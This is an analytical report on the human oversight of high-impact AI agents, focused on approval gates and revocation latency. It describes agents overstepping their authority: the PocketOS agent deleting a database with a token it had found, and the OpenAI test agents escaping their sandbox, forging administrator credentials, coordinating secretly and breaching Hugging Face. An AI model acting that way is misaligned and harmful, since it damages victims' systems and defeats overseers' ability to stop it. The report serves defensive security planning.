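# Late revocation and poor human approval as remaining risks in overseeing high-impact AI agents

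## Two human controls on high-impact agents, and the risk they leave

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it carry out a task in several steps and act on real systems. For example, an agent can open an invoice, compare it with the purchase order and pay it. Organisations now let agents move money, send data to outsiders and change production systems, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on. They rely on two human controls to keep this safe. A person approves an action before it happens, or withdraws the agent's permission once something has gone wrong. Either control can fail even when it works as designed, because the withdrawal can take effect after the money has left, and the approver can say yes too quickly or without the facts needed to judge.

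### How authority reaches a tool

A model on its own only produces output, mostly text. The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools, files and accounts and runs its steps. It turns the model's output into a real request, sends it and returns the result, which the model uses to work out the next step. A harness may run on an employee's laptop or on a provider's servers. The agent's isolation from the surrounding machine depends on the environment in which the harness runs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, points out that the harness does not provide this isolation by itself.

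A bank, database or mail server acts on an agent's request only if the request carries a credential, which is a token, key or certificate that the agent presents as proof of its authority. Authority is what the agent may do, for whom and for how long. What a credential allows can easily differ from the agent's actual authority, and this difference causes many of the problems with agents.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces authority through five layers: the human user who makes a request, the operator (the organisation that configures the agent and supplies its credentials), the main agent that plans the work, any sub-agents that take on parts of it, and the tool that executes the request. In a well-built chain, authority narrows on the way down. If a clerk who may pay any supplier asks an agent to pay this week's approved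 invoices, the agent's authority should cover only those invoices, and a sub-agent that only looks up bank details should have no power to pay.

Credentials seldom carry that much detail. A typical permission to send email does not specify the recipient or the task. A plain API key (a password that one program uses with another) is cruder still, since the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief who has the key. Surapani and colleagues therefore require authorisation for each tool call. A valid credential shows who is calling, but not whether the person at the top of the chain delegated this particular action.

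OpenAI recommends matching an agent's access more closely to its task. When a person gives an agent a job, the system creates a task token tied to that person, agent and purpose. The harness then exchanges this token for narrower credentials, each valid for a short time and for one resource and action. In practice, access is often much looser. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* describes customers of large American banks who gave their personal agents a username and password. Such a password lets the agent do everything the customer can do in the account, and it is not tied to a task or set to expire early.

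In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a company that runs software for rental businesses, found an access token stored on the user's machine. Abdelwahab reports what happened, as described by the database's host, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Because the token gave access to the whole account, the agent could use it to delete a production volume, the storage that held the customer's data. Railway's system accepted the request as it would have accepted one from an ordinary script. Nobody had asked for a deletion, but the agent took it for a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Overreach is an action like this one, which the agent's permissions allow but which falls outside its task.

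### What makes an action high-impact

An action is high-impact if its effect is costly, regulated or hard to undo. Surapani and colleagues say that external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments (releases of new software into production) need fresh approval from the owner of the authority. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also asks for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

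Whether an action can be undone depends as much on the surrounding system as on the action. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the programming interface, where deletion was immediate and there was no undo option. Railway extended the 48-hour window to that interface only after the incident. An action that is hard to undo may still be reversible. Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered all the customer's data, but the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, records significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. Even on Abdelwahab's more favourable account, the customer's business suffered before the data was recovered.

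Disclosure is harder to undo than deletion. Reading a confidential file does not change the system that holds it, but once an outsider has the contents, restoring a backup cannot undo the disclosure.

Cost is the easiest criterion to write into software, because a rule can compare a payment with a threshold, but on its own it misses a lot. In August 2026 Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), drew attention to an assistant that had got its user into gym classes by making changes in the booking system that the user had not approved. In the process it removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not reverse the removal. No spending limit would have caught this, and the customer who lost the place had no part in the arrangement. A spending limit can also miss legal effects, because a small subscription fee may come with a binding contract.

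Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best available figures on how common such actions are. The company, which develops the Claude models, had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% of the calls (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where a mistaken edit is usually easy to undo. Anthropic could not see what its customers' wider systems did with the calls, so some of the actions may have been simulated and some human reviews may have been missed.

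If the share of irreversible actions is near 1%, having a person review each one seems feasible for agents in general. But a particular agent's share can be far above the average. An agent that pays suppliers all day takes a hard-to-reverse action with every payment.

### Approval before, revocation after

The earlier of the two controls is the approval gate, where the agent must wait for a person to approve or reject a proposed action. For example, when the agent proposes a payment, the harness or the payment system holds it for a reviewer. If the reviewer approves it, the payment goes ahead; otherwise, the agent must stop or find another way.

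Revocation, the later control, means withdrawing authority that someone has already granted. A person notices that something is wrong, or answers an alarm, then decides to act and cancels a token, disables an account or cuts a connection. Some products make the last step very quick. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), written by Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes a single switch in the company's Claude Cowork product that disables the agents' connections to other systems for every user in an organisation, including those in the middle of a session. Pressing the switch is only one part of the total stopping delay, the time from the first harmful action until no further effect can occur.

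In theory, each control covers a weakness of the other. An approval gate can prevent an action only if someone thought to gate it. Revocation remains available when an agent does something unexpected, but it cannot undo a completed action. Neither control prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the interface the agent used had no gate and the data was gone before anyone could have revoked the token.

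Both controls depend on how quickly people can act. According to the OECD entry, the deletion of the database and its backups took nine seconds. Clinton thinks a misbehaving agent most resembles an incident caused by an insider, and he cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain one. He wants security teams that can respond in minutes. That would be much faster, but at nine seconds each, an agent could still complete 33 deletions during a five-minute response. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, questions whether emergency kill switches and rollbacks will always be effective against agents that work at superhuman speed.

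A gate makes the agent wait for approval, so it cannot act before the reviewer decides, but the work then moves at the reviewer's pace. An organisation that gated every step would lose most of what it wanted from an agent, a drawback that *Regulating AI Agents* also recognises. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and treats approval of each action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends human decisions at points chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

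This seems right, but it means that revocation is the only human control on every action the organisation leaves ungated, and revocation is the control that agent speed weakens most. Adding gates gives reviewers more requests to read and less time for each.

### Measuring what remains

Residual risk is the risk that remains with controls in place. No organisation that uses agents for real work eliminates it, and Clinton argues that security chiefs should not try to. They should instead make the risk visible and bounded so that someone with the authority to accept it can do so deliberately. This requires a way to estimate the size of the risk, and OpenAI proposes three measures.

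- The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after the organisation has enforced its security controls.
- The maximum completed effect is the gravest result that the agent can bring about before it reaches the next point where somebody or something independent of it must decide.

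OpenAI's guide uses an invoice case that helps show how an employee, conventional software and an agent differ. An employee who processes invoices compares each one with the purchase order and the vendor's record, and asks a superior when something looks like a new commitment. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an input falls outside them. A company would want an agent because it can interpret the invoice and related letters and adapt when information is missing. Suppose the agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it because invoice processing needs the service. The vendor and amount are permitted and every technical check passes, but nobody asked for the renewal, and signing a contract has legal consequences that paying an approved invoice does not.

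The agent's reachable surface here includes the invoices, the correspondence and the payment system. A list of permitted vendors and a limit on each payment shrink the effective blast radius, but they don't prevent the renewal, which is with a permitted vendor and within the limit. Without an approval gate, the maximum completed effect includes a binding contract. With a gate on new commitments, a person must approve the renewal, while routine invoices go through as before. OpenAI's own remedy is this kind of gate, combined with limiting the agent's authority to the assigned task.

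An approval gate restricts only the actions that pass through it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot send a bad one on its own, but it has already read the sensitive records, and its permissions may let it disclose them another way. The blast radius can therefore stay large even when the most obvious action requires approval.

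The measures also need to be based on what the agent's access allows, because its past behavior is a weak guide. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that helped with security incidents by reading logs, posting messages and drafting documents. In November 2025 the company moved it to a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, before any human had joined, the agent found the root cause and asked a second agent, which could write code, for a fix. Nobody had planned for this, but a person still had to review the code before it reached production, so the agents could do no more than propose a change. One benign case at one company doesn't show that such review requirements generally hold, but this one didn't depend on anyone predicting what the new model would do.

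### A payment agent in numbers

An invented example, with figures chosen for easy calculation, illustrates both controls. A company has an agent that makes 120 payments an hour, or one every 30 seconds on average. Twelve of those payments are large enough to need approval, and a single reviewer handles them all. The agent's access tokens last 60 minutes, so a token issued at 10:00 expires at 11:00.

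A large payment reaches the reviewer every five minutes on average, so the reviewer can spend no longer than that on each without falling behind. The other 108 payments in the hour are small and go out without a human decision. OpenAI's definition of maximum completed effect covers everything completed before the next independent decision. If nobody intervenes for an hour, the effect on the ungated side is therefore the sum of all 108 payments, not just the largest payment.

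## The time between the first harmful action and an effective stop

The last calculation used an assumed hour for how long a faulty payment agent keeps paying. The actual time, or total stopping delay, consists of four delays that normally follow one another.

- **Detection** runs from the first harmful action until a person or an alarm flags it.
- **Decision** runs from that flag until somebody with the power to stop the agent gives the order.
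- **Revocation** runs from the order until no system accepts an action under the old authority. This is the revocation latency, and it depends on how long tokens last and how news of a cancellation reaches the systems that accept them.
- **Work in flight** accounts for any time left after that, because jobs that the agent started earlier may still be running and somebody has to cancel them or let them finish.

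An organisation with good logs can time each part of this interval separately, which is useful because the parts have different remedies. Better monitoring shortens detection, but it does not shorten the delay that follows when nobody knows who is authorised to switch the agent off.

If the agent acts at a steady rate, the four parts give the number of harmful actions:

harmful actions = rate of action × total delay

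total delay = detection + decision + revocation + work in flight

The formula is crude because it counts every action after the first harmful one as harmful and ignores how much damage each action does. For an agent that misdirects one payment in ten, it overstates the number of harmful actions tenfold. It is useful for agents that do damage by repetition, but not for a nine-second deletion like the one at PocketOS. Running more copies of a repeating agent raises the rate, so ten copies with the same fault do ten times the damage in the same delay.

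### The payment agent on the clock

Suppose a thief has altered the bank details in the company's supplier records, and every payment from 10:00 onwards goes to the thief's account. The agent makes two payments a minute. The large ones look normal to the reviewer, who approves them. An employee notices the problem at 10:10, and at 10:15 a manager orders the agent's access withdrawn.

After the order, the agent cannot get a new token, but its current one works until its 60 minutes run out because the payment system checks only the expiry time. Work in flight is zero here, so no payment leaves once the system starts refusing the token. The table compares this arrangement with one in which the company can notify every system of the cancellation within a minute.

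| How revocation takes effect | Detection | Decision | Revocation | Total delay | Payments sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token expires, worst case | 10 min | 5 min | 60 min | 75 min | 150 |
| Token expires, average case | 10 min | 5 min | 30 min | 45 min | 90 |
| Notice to all systems | 10 min | 5 min | 1 min | 16 min | 32 |

In the worst case, the agent renewed its token just before 10:15 and can pay until 11:15. If the order comes at a random moment in the token's life, the time remaining is equally likely to be anything from zero to 60 minutes, with an average of 30.

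A more alert reviewer would change these figures only a little. Twelve of the 120 payments made each hour need approval, so a reviewer who refused all twelve would reduce the totals to 135, 81 and about 29. The amount of money lost could fall by much more, because the largest payments are the ones that need approval.

Moving from the worst case to one-minute notice prevents 118 payments, which makes the technical change worthwhile. Shortening the notice time further helps much less, because detection and decision now take up 15 of the 16 minutes. Cutting it from a minute to a second would prevent at most two more payments, while noticing the fraud in five minutes instead of ten would prevent ten.

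The balance shifts further if nobody notices for a day. Assuming the agent works around the clock and the decision still takes five minutes, 3,010 payments go out in the worst case for the token and 2,892 with one-minute notice. Fast revocation still prevents 118 payments, but they are now only 4% of the total. The total therefore depends heavily on whether people can realistically notice and decide within the 15 minutes allowed.

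### OpenAI and Hugging Face, summer 2026

The best documented durations come from an incident at OpenAI. The company was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the dates here come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026.

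On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning inside OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced the activity to one of the tests and found that the agents were using an internal software server to leave one another messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The activity continued until it knocked the server out late on 4 July.

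A new alert on 5 July led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of the server. The responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the revocation to 4 July, based on an August talk by OpenAI, but the difference hardly affects the delays. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

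The agents regained internet access within about a day of the restart. Their intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July and ended without OpenAI's involvement. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own infrastructure before the two companies connected their investigations. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

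The alert that finally led OpenAI to its own agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned activity on OpenAI's internal systems, and nobody had yet connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. On 20 July they blocked the test and initially denied the research workloads all outbound network access. They also asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and according to Willison, this was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

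Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had ended all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which was still handling a little traffic.

These dates give five intervals that correspond roughly to parts of the stopping delay.

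| From | To | Part of the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, 27 June | Credentials revoked, 5 July | Decision (at first, not to stop) | 8 days |
| Security incident opened, 5 July | Rebuilt server running, 6 July | Carrying out the stop | 5 h 26 min |
| First internal data taken from Hugging Face, 11 July | Alert at OpenAI, 19 July | Detection | 8 days 7 h |
| Alert, 19 July | Responders begin stopping runs | Decision | 5 h 34 min |
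| Responders begin stopping runs, 19 July | Deletion of an administrator account that an agent had created, 20 July | Carrying out the stop | 7 h 18 min |

The technical steps took hours, while detection and the first decision each took more than a week. Even in the 5 hours 34 minutes on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, and created the administrator account in the last row of the table.

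The length of the delay depends on which events mark its start and end. Containment on 20 July came about nine days after data was first taken from Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports an earlier sign in late May, about eight weeks before containment, when an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. For the harm inside Hugging Face, the delay was only about two and a half days, because Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself.

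### The rate of action

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is the company's reconstruction of the attack. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions that investigators recovered. The first took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The recovered actions averaged about 163 an hour over nearly 108 hours, or one every 22 seconds. The invented payment agent is slightly slower, with a payment every 30 seconds.

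The count starts two days before the agents first took data from Hugging Face's systems, so it includes preparation elsewhere. It includes only recovered actions, and there may have been more.

The pace rose sharply, from 1,135 actions on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July by noze's count. An hour's delay on the 11th therefore allowed about 320 actions on average, nearly seven times as many as an hour on the 10th. An organisation that uses the formula for planning should enter the agent's highest plausible rate, because an agent that has just found a way in may speed up while people are still working out what has happened.

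The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of Hugging Face's own response. If the agents had continued at their average rate until OpenAI began stopping runs on 19 July, the count would have reached about 41,700. They might instead have found what they were looking for and moved on. Still, most organisations whose agents cause harm elsewhere cannot expect the victim to stop the agents first.

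### Why detection and decision took so long

OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged the activity on 27 June, roughly a day after the agents first gained administrator control of the server. The responders correctly traced it to the test but wrongly judged that the run could continue. The nature of the test may have contributed to this error, though OpenAI doesn't give that as the reason. An evaluation of hacking skill is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like an attack, so responders could find an innocent explanation for almost any alert. A similar difficulty would arise with any agent whose normal work resembles misuse, such as one that moves large sums or deletes old records all day.

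The leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' messages to one another were, although colleagues had seen such messages in May. They treated the episode as a compromised server and repaired it. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

Hugging Face had a milder version of the same problem. According to noze, several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their severity in time or connected them while it was under way. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents spread through its internal systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

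Hugging Face also had to work out which credentials the agents had touched before it could be sure it had replaced them all. AI models helped it do this in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, so it switched to a model it could run on its own machines. A company that plans to use AI in its response should check beforehand whether the model will handle such requests, since a refusal during an incident adds to the delay.

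OpenAI's main change is to the process for deciding when to stop a run. Its monitoring system, which examines the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and is building tools to halt tests across the whole company at once.

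On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new pause rule, doubt that lasts half an hour is itself a sufficient reason. Staff will therefore sometimes interrupt legitimate work, which can cause significant losses on a long research run or a busy payment system. This seems acceptable where the possible harm is severe, and OpenAI limits the rule to such alerts.

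Even so, the two half-hours add up to an hour. At the average pace of 11 July, the agents would have taken about 320 actions in that time, and the payment agent would have sent 120 payments before revocation began. The invented company needed 15 minutes for detection and decision, a quarter of the target OpenAI set after a serious incident. This suggests the figures of 150, 90 and 32 payments are optimistic. OpenAI eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically, and it is already working on a way to end tests when the people it pages do not respond.

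OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, pausing the agents within an hour of the page could have prevented the intrusion. But OpenAI was assessing its own system, after investigators knew what to look for. The alert of 27 June also shows that a page is useful only if somebody acts on it.

Little outside evidence confirms the response times. OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behaviour, but their review covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The decision of 27 June and the response after 19 July lie outside that period, so the account of them rests mainly on OpenAI's word. OpenAI has little reason to invent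 such an unflattering account, and Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July independently supports the claim that Hugging Face had already contained the attack and replaced the affected credentials.

### Credentials that OpenAI had not granted

A faster human response would have shortened the delay, but revocation still would not have been enough. The agents broke into Hugging Face with its users' credentials, which they had found exposed on the internet, and then with others they took from Hugging Face itself, rather than with authority OpenAI had given them. On OpenAI's systems, they created administrator accounts and forged credentials.

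On 5 July, OpenAI cancelled the agents' credentials and stopped giving new research workloads the shared credential that earlier agents had misused. The revocation worked by the usual definition, since the old authority was gone, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The total stopping delay can therefore keep growing even when revocation latency is close to zero.

Credentials that an agent finds are hard to revoke. An organisation can withdraw a permission that it granted and recorded, but it may not know that its agent has picked up someone else's password. Even if it does know, it usually has to ask the issuing service to cancel the password. OpenAI had to ask Hugging Face to do this on 20 July. It also found that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, so a complete revocation would have needed the cooperation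 of several outside companies.

Responders must also deal with credentials that agents make for themselves. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They had used material left over from the earlier activity to forge a new administrator credential. Cancelling that credential alone would have achieved little, because they could have made another.

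Forlini reports that METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that communicated through an improvised message board, and that some 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that found a working credential could post it there for the others, so they could still have used it after that agent was shut down.

Most of the measures that stopped the agents did not revoke authority the agents had been given. OpenAI ended the test runs, cut their network access and later locked away the models. Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access, replaced its own stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

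An ordinary business agent is much less likely to behave like this. The agents in the incident were working on extremely hard tasks, some of which may have been impossible, and without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterwards, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the company used the harness and instructions from its ordinary products. But the PocketOS agent, which was in normal commercial use, also acted with a token it had found. Cancelling only the credentials its owner had deliberately given it would have left that token working.

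A company that relies on revocation needs to know which credentials it issued to its agents and which others they could find. It also needs a way to end an agent's run or cut its network connection regardless of which credentials the agent holds.

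## How long a revoked credential keeps working

Even when an organisation revokes the right credential, other systems may keep accepting it for seconds, minutes or hours. This delay, called revocation latency, depends mainly on how each system checks credentials, so engineers can shorten it before anything goes wrong.

### Why a service still accepts the credential

Many services use OAuth 2.0, a standard way for a program to act with someone else's permission. The program presents an access token, which is often self-contained, meaning the service can check it without contacting the server that issued it. The payment agent from the earlier example would use such a token.

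1. The agent asks the issuer, usually the company's identity provider, for a token. The issuer checks that the agent still has permission, writes the permissions and an expiry time into the token, and signs it.
2. The agent attaches the token to a payment request.
3. The payment system checks the signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer.
4. A manager cancels the agent's authority at the issuer. The token itself does not change, so it still passes both checks.
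5. The payment system accepts the token until it expires. The issuer's first chance to refuse comes when the agent asks for a new one.

Saved permission decisions cause a similar delay, because a service may look up an agent's permissions once and reuse the answer for several minutes. Large cloud providers also keep copies of their permission lists on many servers, and a change takes time to reach them all. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) treats every token as a cached copy of an earlier permission, so the token can be out of date.

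### Asking the issuer or notifying the service

A service can avoid accepting revoked tokens by checking each one with the issuer when it arrives, a process called introspection in OAuth. If the service never reuses an earlier result, a revocation takes effect at the agent's next request. However, every action then requires an extra network trip, and the service depends on the issuer being available.

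The issuer and the services can instead notify each other of security changes, including revocations, as they happen. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) contrasts this with introspection and with OAuth's revocation endpoint, which clients use to send the issuer a request to cancel a token.

Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, has been generally available in its identity system Entra since January 2022. When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra notifies services such as Exchange Online. The next time the client presents its unexpired token, the service rejects it and sends the client back to Entra, which checks again whether the user should have access. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes.

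Because these sessions now rely mainly on notices to cut off access, Microsoft lets their tokens last up to 28 hours, compared with the usual default of one hour. Microsoft argues that the longer lifetime makes applications more stable without weakening security, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. The caution is reasonable, because expiry is the fallback if a notice never takes effect. The payment agent makes 120 payments an hour, so a 28-hour token could allow 3,360 payments after a failed revocation.

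### Propagation times at the large providers

The published times vary widely, even within one provider.

| Provider and change | Time to take effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: account disabled or sessions revoked | Near real time, up to 15 minutes | Documentation |
| Microsoft: access policy or group membership changed | Up to one day | Documentation |
| Google Cloud: access policy changed | Typically 2 minutes, potentially 7 or longer | Documentation |
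| Google Cloud: group membership changed | Typically several minutes, potentially hours or longer | Documentation |
| Google: API key deleted | Median about 16 minutes, longest about 23 | Outside test |
| AWS: permission policy changed | A few minutes | Documentation |

How a company revokes access can matter more than which provider it uses. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* explains that removing someone from a group generally takes longer to take effect than adding them, and that changes to nested groups take longer still. A company that gives its agents authority through groups, which is convenient for administrators, may therefore have chosen the slowest way to revoke it. For urgent cases, Microsoft recommends revoking the user's sessions directly instead of waiting for a group change to spread.

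According to *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, nobody can revoke a temporary credential once AWS has issued it. But AWS checks the credential's permissions at every request, so an administrator can make a valid credential useless by changing those permissions. For example, the administrator can add a rule that denies every request made with a credential issued before a chosen time. Policy changes can take a few minutes to take effect, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, while some temporary credentials can last 36 hours.

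The outside test in the table concerned API keys for Google services. Joe Leon of the security company Aikido described it in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. According to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*, the researchers ran ten trials over two days. In each trial they created a key, deleted it and then sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. Some servers refused the key within seconds while others still accepted it, so anyone who kept trying could eventually reach a server where the key still worked. An agent that automatically retries failed requests could do the same without intending to evade the revocation.

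Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Yet daily.dev's summary of Leon's post puts the delay at about five seconds for Google's service account keys and about a minute for its newer Gemini keys. Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds* reports that an earlier researcher found a delay of only four seconds on AWS. The 23-minute delay therefore seems to result from how Google built this system. At the payment agent's pace, a delay that long would allow 46 more payments.

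### Limits on the number of actions

Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, compares four ways a revocation can take effect. Each limits how many actions an agent can complete after the issuer starts the revocation. In the formulas, v is the agent's speed. Parakhin's simulation measures time in abstract units called ticks, and its agent, which copies sales records, performs 100 operations per tick.

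| Method | Upper limit | Values in the simulation | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed notice | v × network delay | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Check on use | v × (network delay + check delay) | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Token expiry | v × token lifetime | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Renewal after n operations | n | 50 | 50 |

With the last method, the issuer gives the agent a credential that is good for n operations. After the nth, the agent must ask for another, and the issuer refuses if someone has revoked the agent's authority. If the agent has used 20 of 50 operations when someone revokes its authority, it can complete at most 30 more, however fast it works.

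The simulated totals match the formulas exactly, but this is weak evidence for how real systems behave. The agent worked at a constant speed and the delays were fixed in advance, so the simulation could hardly have given other totals. The comparison between checks and pushed notices also depends on the chosen values. The simulation assumed a network delay of one tick for checks and five for pushed notices; with five for both, checks would have allowed 2,800 operations. Most of the delay for checks came from the 23 ticks between checks, so a service that checked with the issuer at every request would allow far fewer operations after revocation.

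Parakhin's other two scenarios produced different rankings. In a simulated bank with slower agents, pushed notices allowed about 15 unauthorised operations on average, expiry 30, the operation limit 32 and checks 35. In a scenario where an agent suddenly sped up and the system revoked its access automatically, checks allowed the fewest, about 11, while the operation limit allowed 16, pushed notices 108 and expiry 2,951. The operation limit wasn't always the best method, but it was the only one whose maximum number of unauthorised operations did not grow with the agent's speed.

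An operation limit can be a poor choice for a slow agent. At two payments a minute, the payment agent would take 25 minutes to use up 50 operations, whereas a notice that arrives within a minute would stop it after about two payments. In the worst case, the limit allows fewer actions only when it is smaller than the number of operations the agent can perform before the alternative takes effect. An agent that makes 100 requests a second could make 6,000 in the minute before a notice arrives, so a limit of 50 would be a great improvement.

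A smaller n gives more protection but requires more renewals. Parakhin estimates the overhead at 2% when n is 50 and 10% when n is 10. The limit applies to each credential separately, so ten sub-agents with 50 operations each could complete 500 between them. Something outside the agent's control has to keep the count, or a misbehaving agent could reset it.

None of this helps if the first operation does the damage. The PocketOS agent needed only one deletion, which a limit of 50 operations would have allowed. Parakhin acknowledges that the limit restricts the number of operations, not their effect, and that a compromised agent could choose the 50 most harmful ones. For a high-impact action, the limit n would have to be one. The agent would then need the issuer's permission every time, which adds about as much overhead as introspection and still wouldn't prevent the action if the agent's authority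 were intact when it asked. Revocation also doesn't take back what the agent has already read.

### Short tokens and automatic renewal

Shorter-lived tokens reduce the worst case. If the payment agent's tokens lasted five minutes instead of 60, it could make at most ten payments after a revocation instead of 120. This works only if the issuer refuses to renew the token, and renewal is usually automatic. According to a draft internet standard at the IETF, widely used systems replace short-lived keys automatically to limit the damage from a leaked one.

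Automatic replacement works well against a thief who has copied a key but cannot obtain the next one. It does not stop the agent itself, which renews its credentials through the proper channel. Until the stop order reaches the issuer, the agent gets a new token every five minutes and keeps working. The AWS rule against older credentials has the same weakness because it does not cover new sessions, so AWS advises administrators to change the underlying permissions as well as revoke the sessions.

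Frequent renewal can also cause failures. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less pleasant to use and less reliable without eliminating the risks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that short-lived credentials suit long-running agents badly because someone has to keep reissuing them. If a renewal fails partway through a task that takes hours, the agent may leave it unfinished.

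### When the issuer does not answer

A service that checks each token with the issuer needs a rule for when the issuer is unreachable. It can accept the request anyway (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). If the payment system fails closed during an hour's outage, 120 legitimate payments have to wait. If it fails open, a revocation has no effect until the issuer is back, and anyone who can block the connection could keep a revoked credential working.

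Bucci, Caballero and Karp write in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that most systems carry on when they cannot complete a check. They want systems to refuse by default and designers to justify any exceptions. Emergency access is one exception, since refusing it may do more harm than an unauthorised entry. Jacob and Hartenstein (2025) write in *To the Best of Knowledge and Belief* that an electronic door lock that refuses everyone during a network failure may shut out the people coming to repair the network. Some payment systems on aeroplanes also accept payments offline and check for overdrafts later.

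Such reconciliation is sensible when the likely loss is small and recoverable. It offers little protection when an agent may delete a database or disclose a confidential file. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes that the component that carries out actions reject all high-consequence ones if it cannot get fresh revocation information. Its design also limits how long a service may reuse saved revocation information. Rejecting only high-consequence actions seems better for most agents, because an outage then stops the dangerous actions while routine reading can continue.

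Even a service that always checks for revocation leaves a tiny gap. Bucci and colleagues point out that a request and a revocation can happen at the same time, so a request may pass its check just before the revocation arrives. Checking also can't recall a job that a system has already accepted.

### Notices that arrive without taking effect

Pushing revocation notices avoids a check at every request, but a notice may appear delivered to the issuer while the agent can still act. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with eight gateways, programs that control which of an agent's calls reach its tools. Each gateway saved a copy of the agent's authority. Two receivers got revocation notices from an identity server, and each was supposed to pass them on to four gateways.

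The researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways and left everything else working. The receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation notice, so the issuer saw a successful delivery. But the receiver's four gateways never got the notice and accepted all the calls assigned to them, 112 of the 225 in total. Every accepted call wrote a file or a database record. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a repeat of the experiment on a second set of machines. When the connection worked, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

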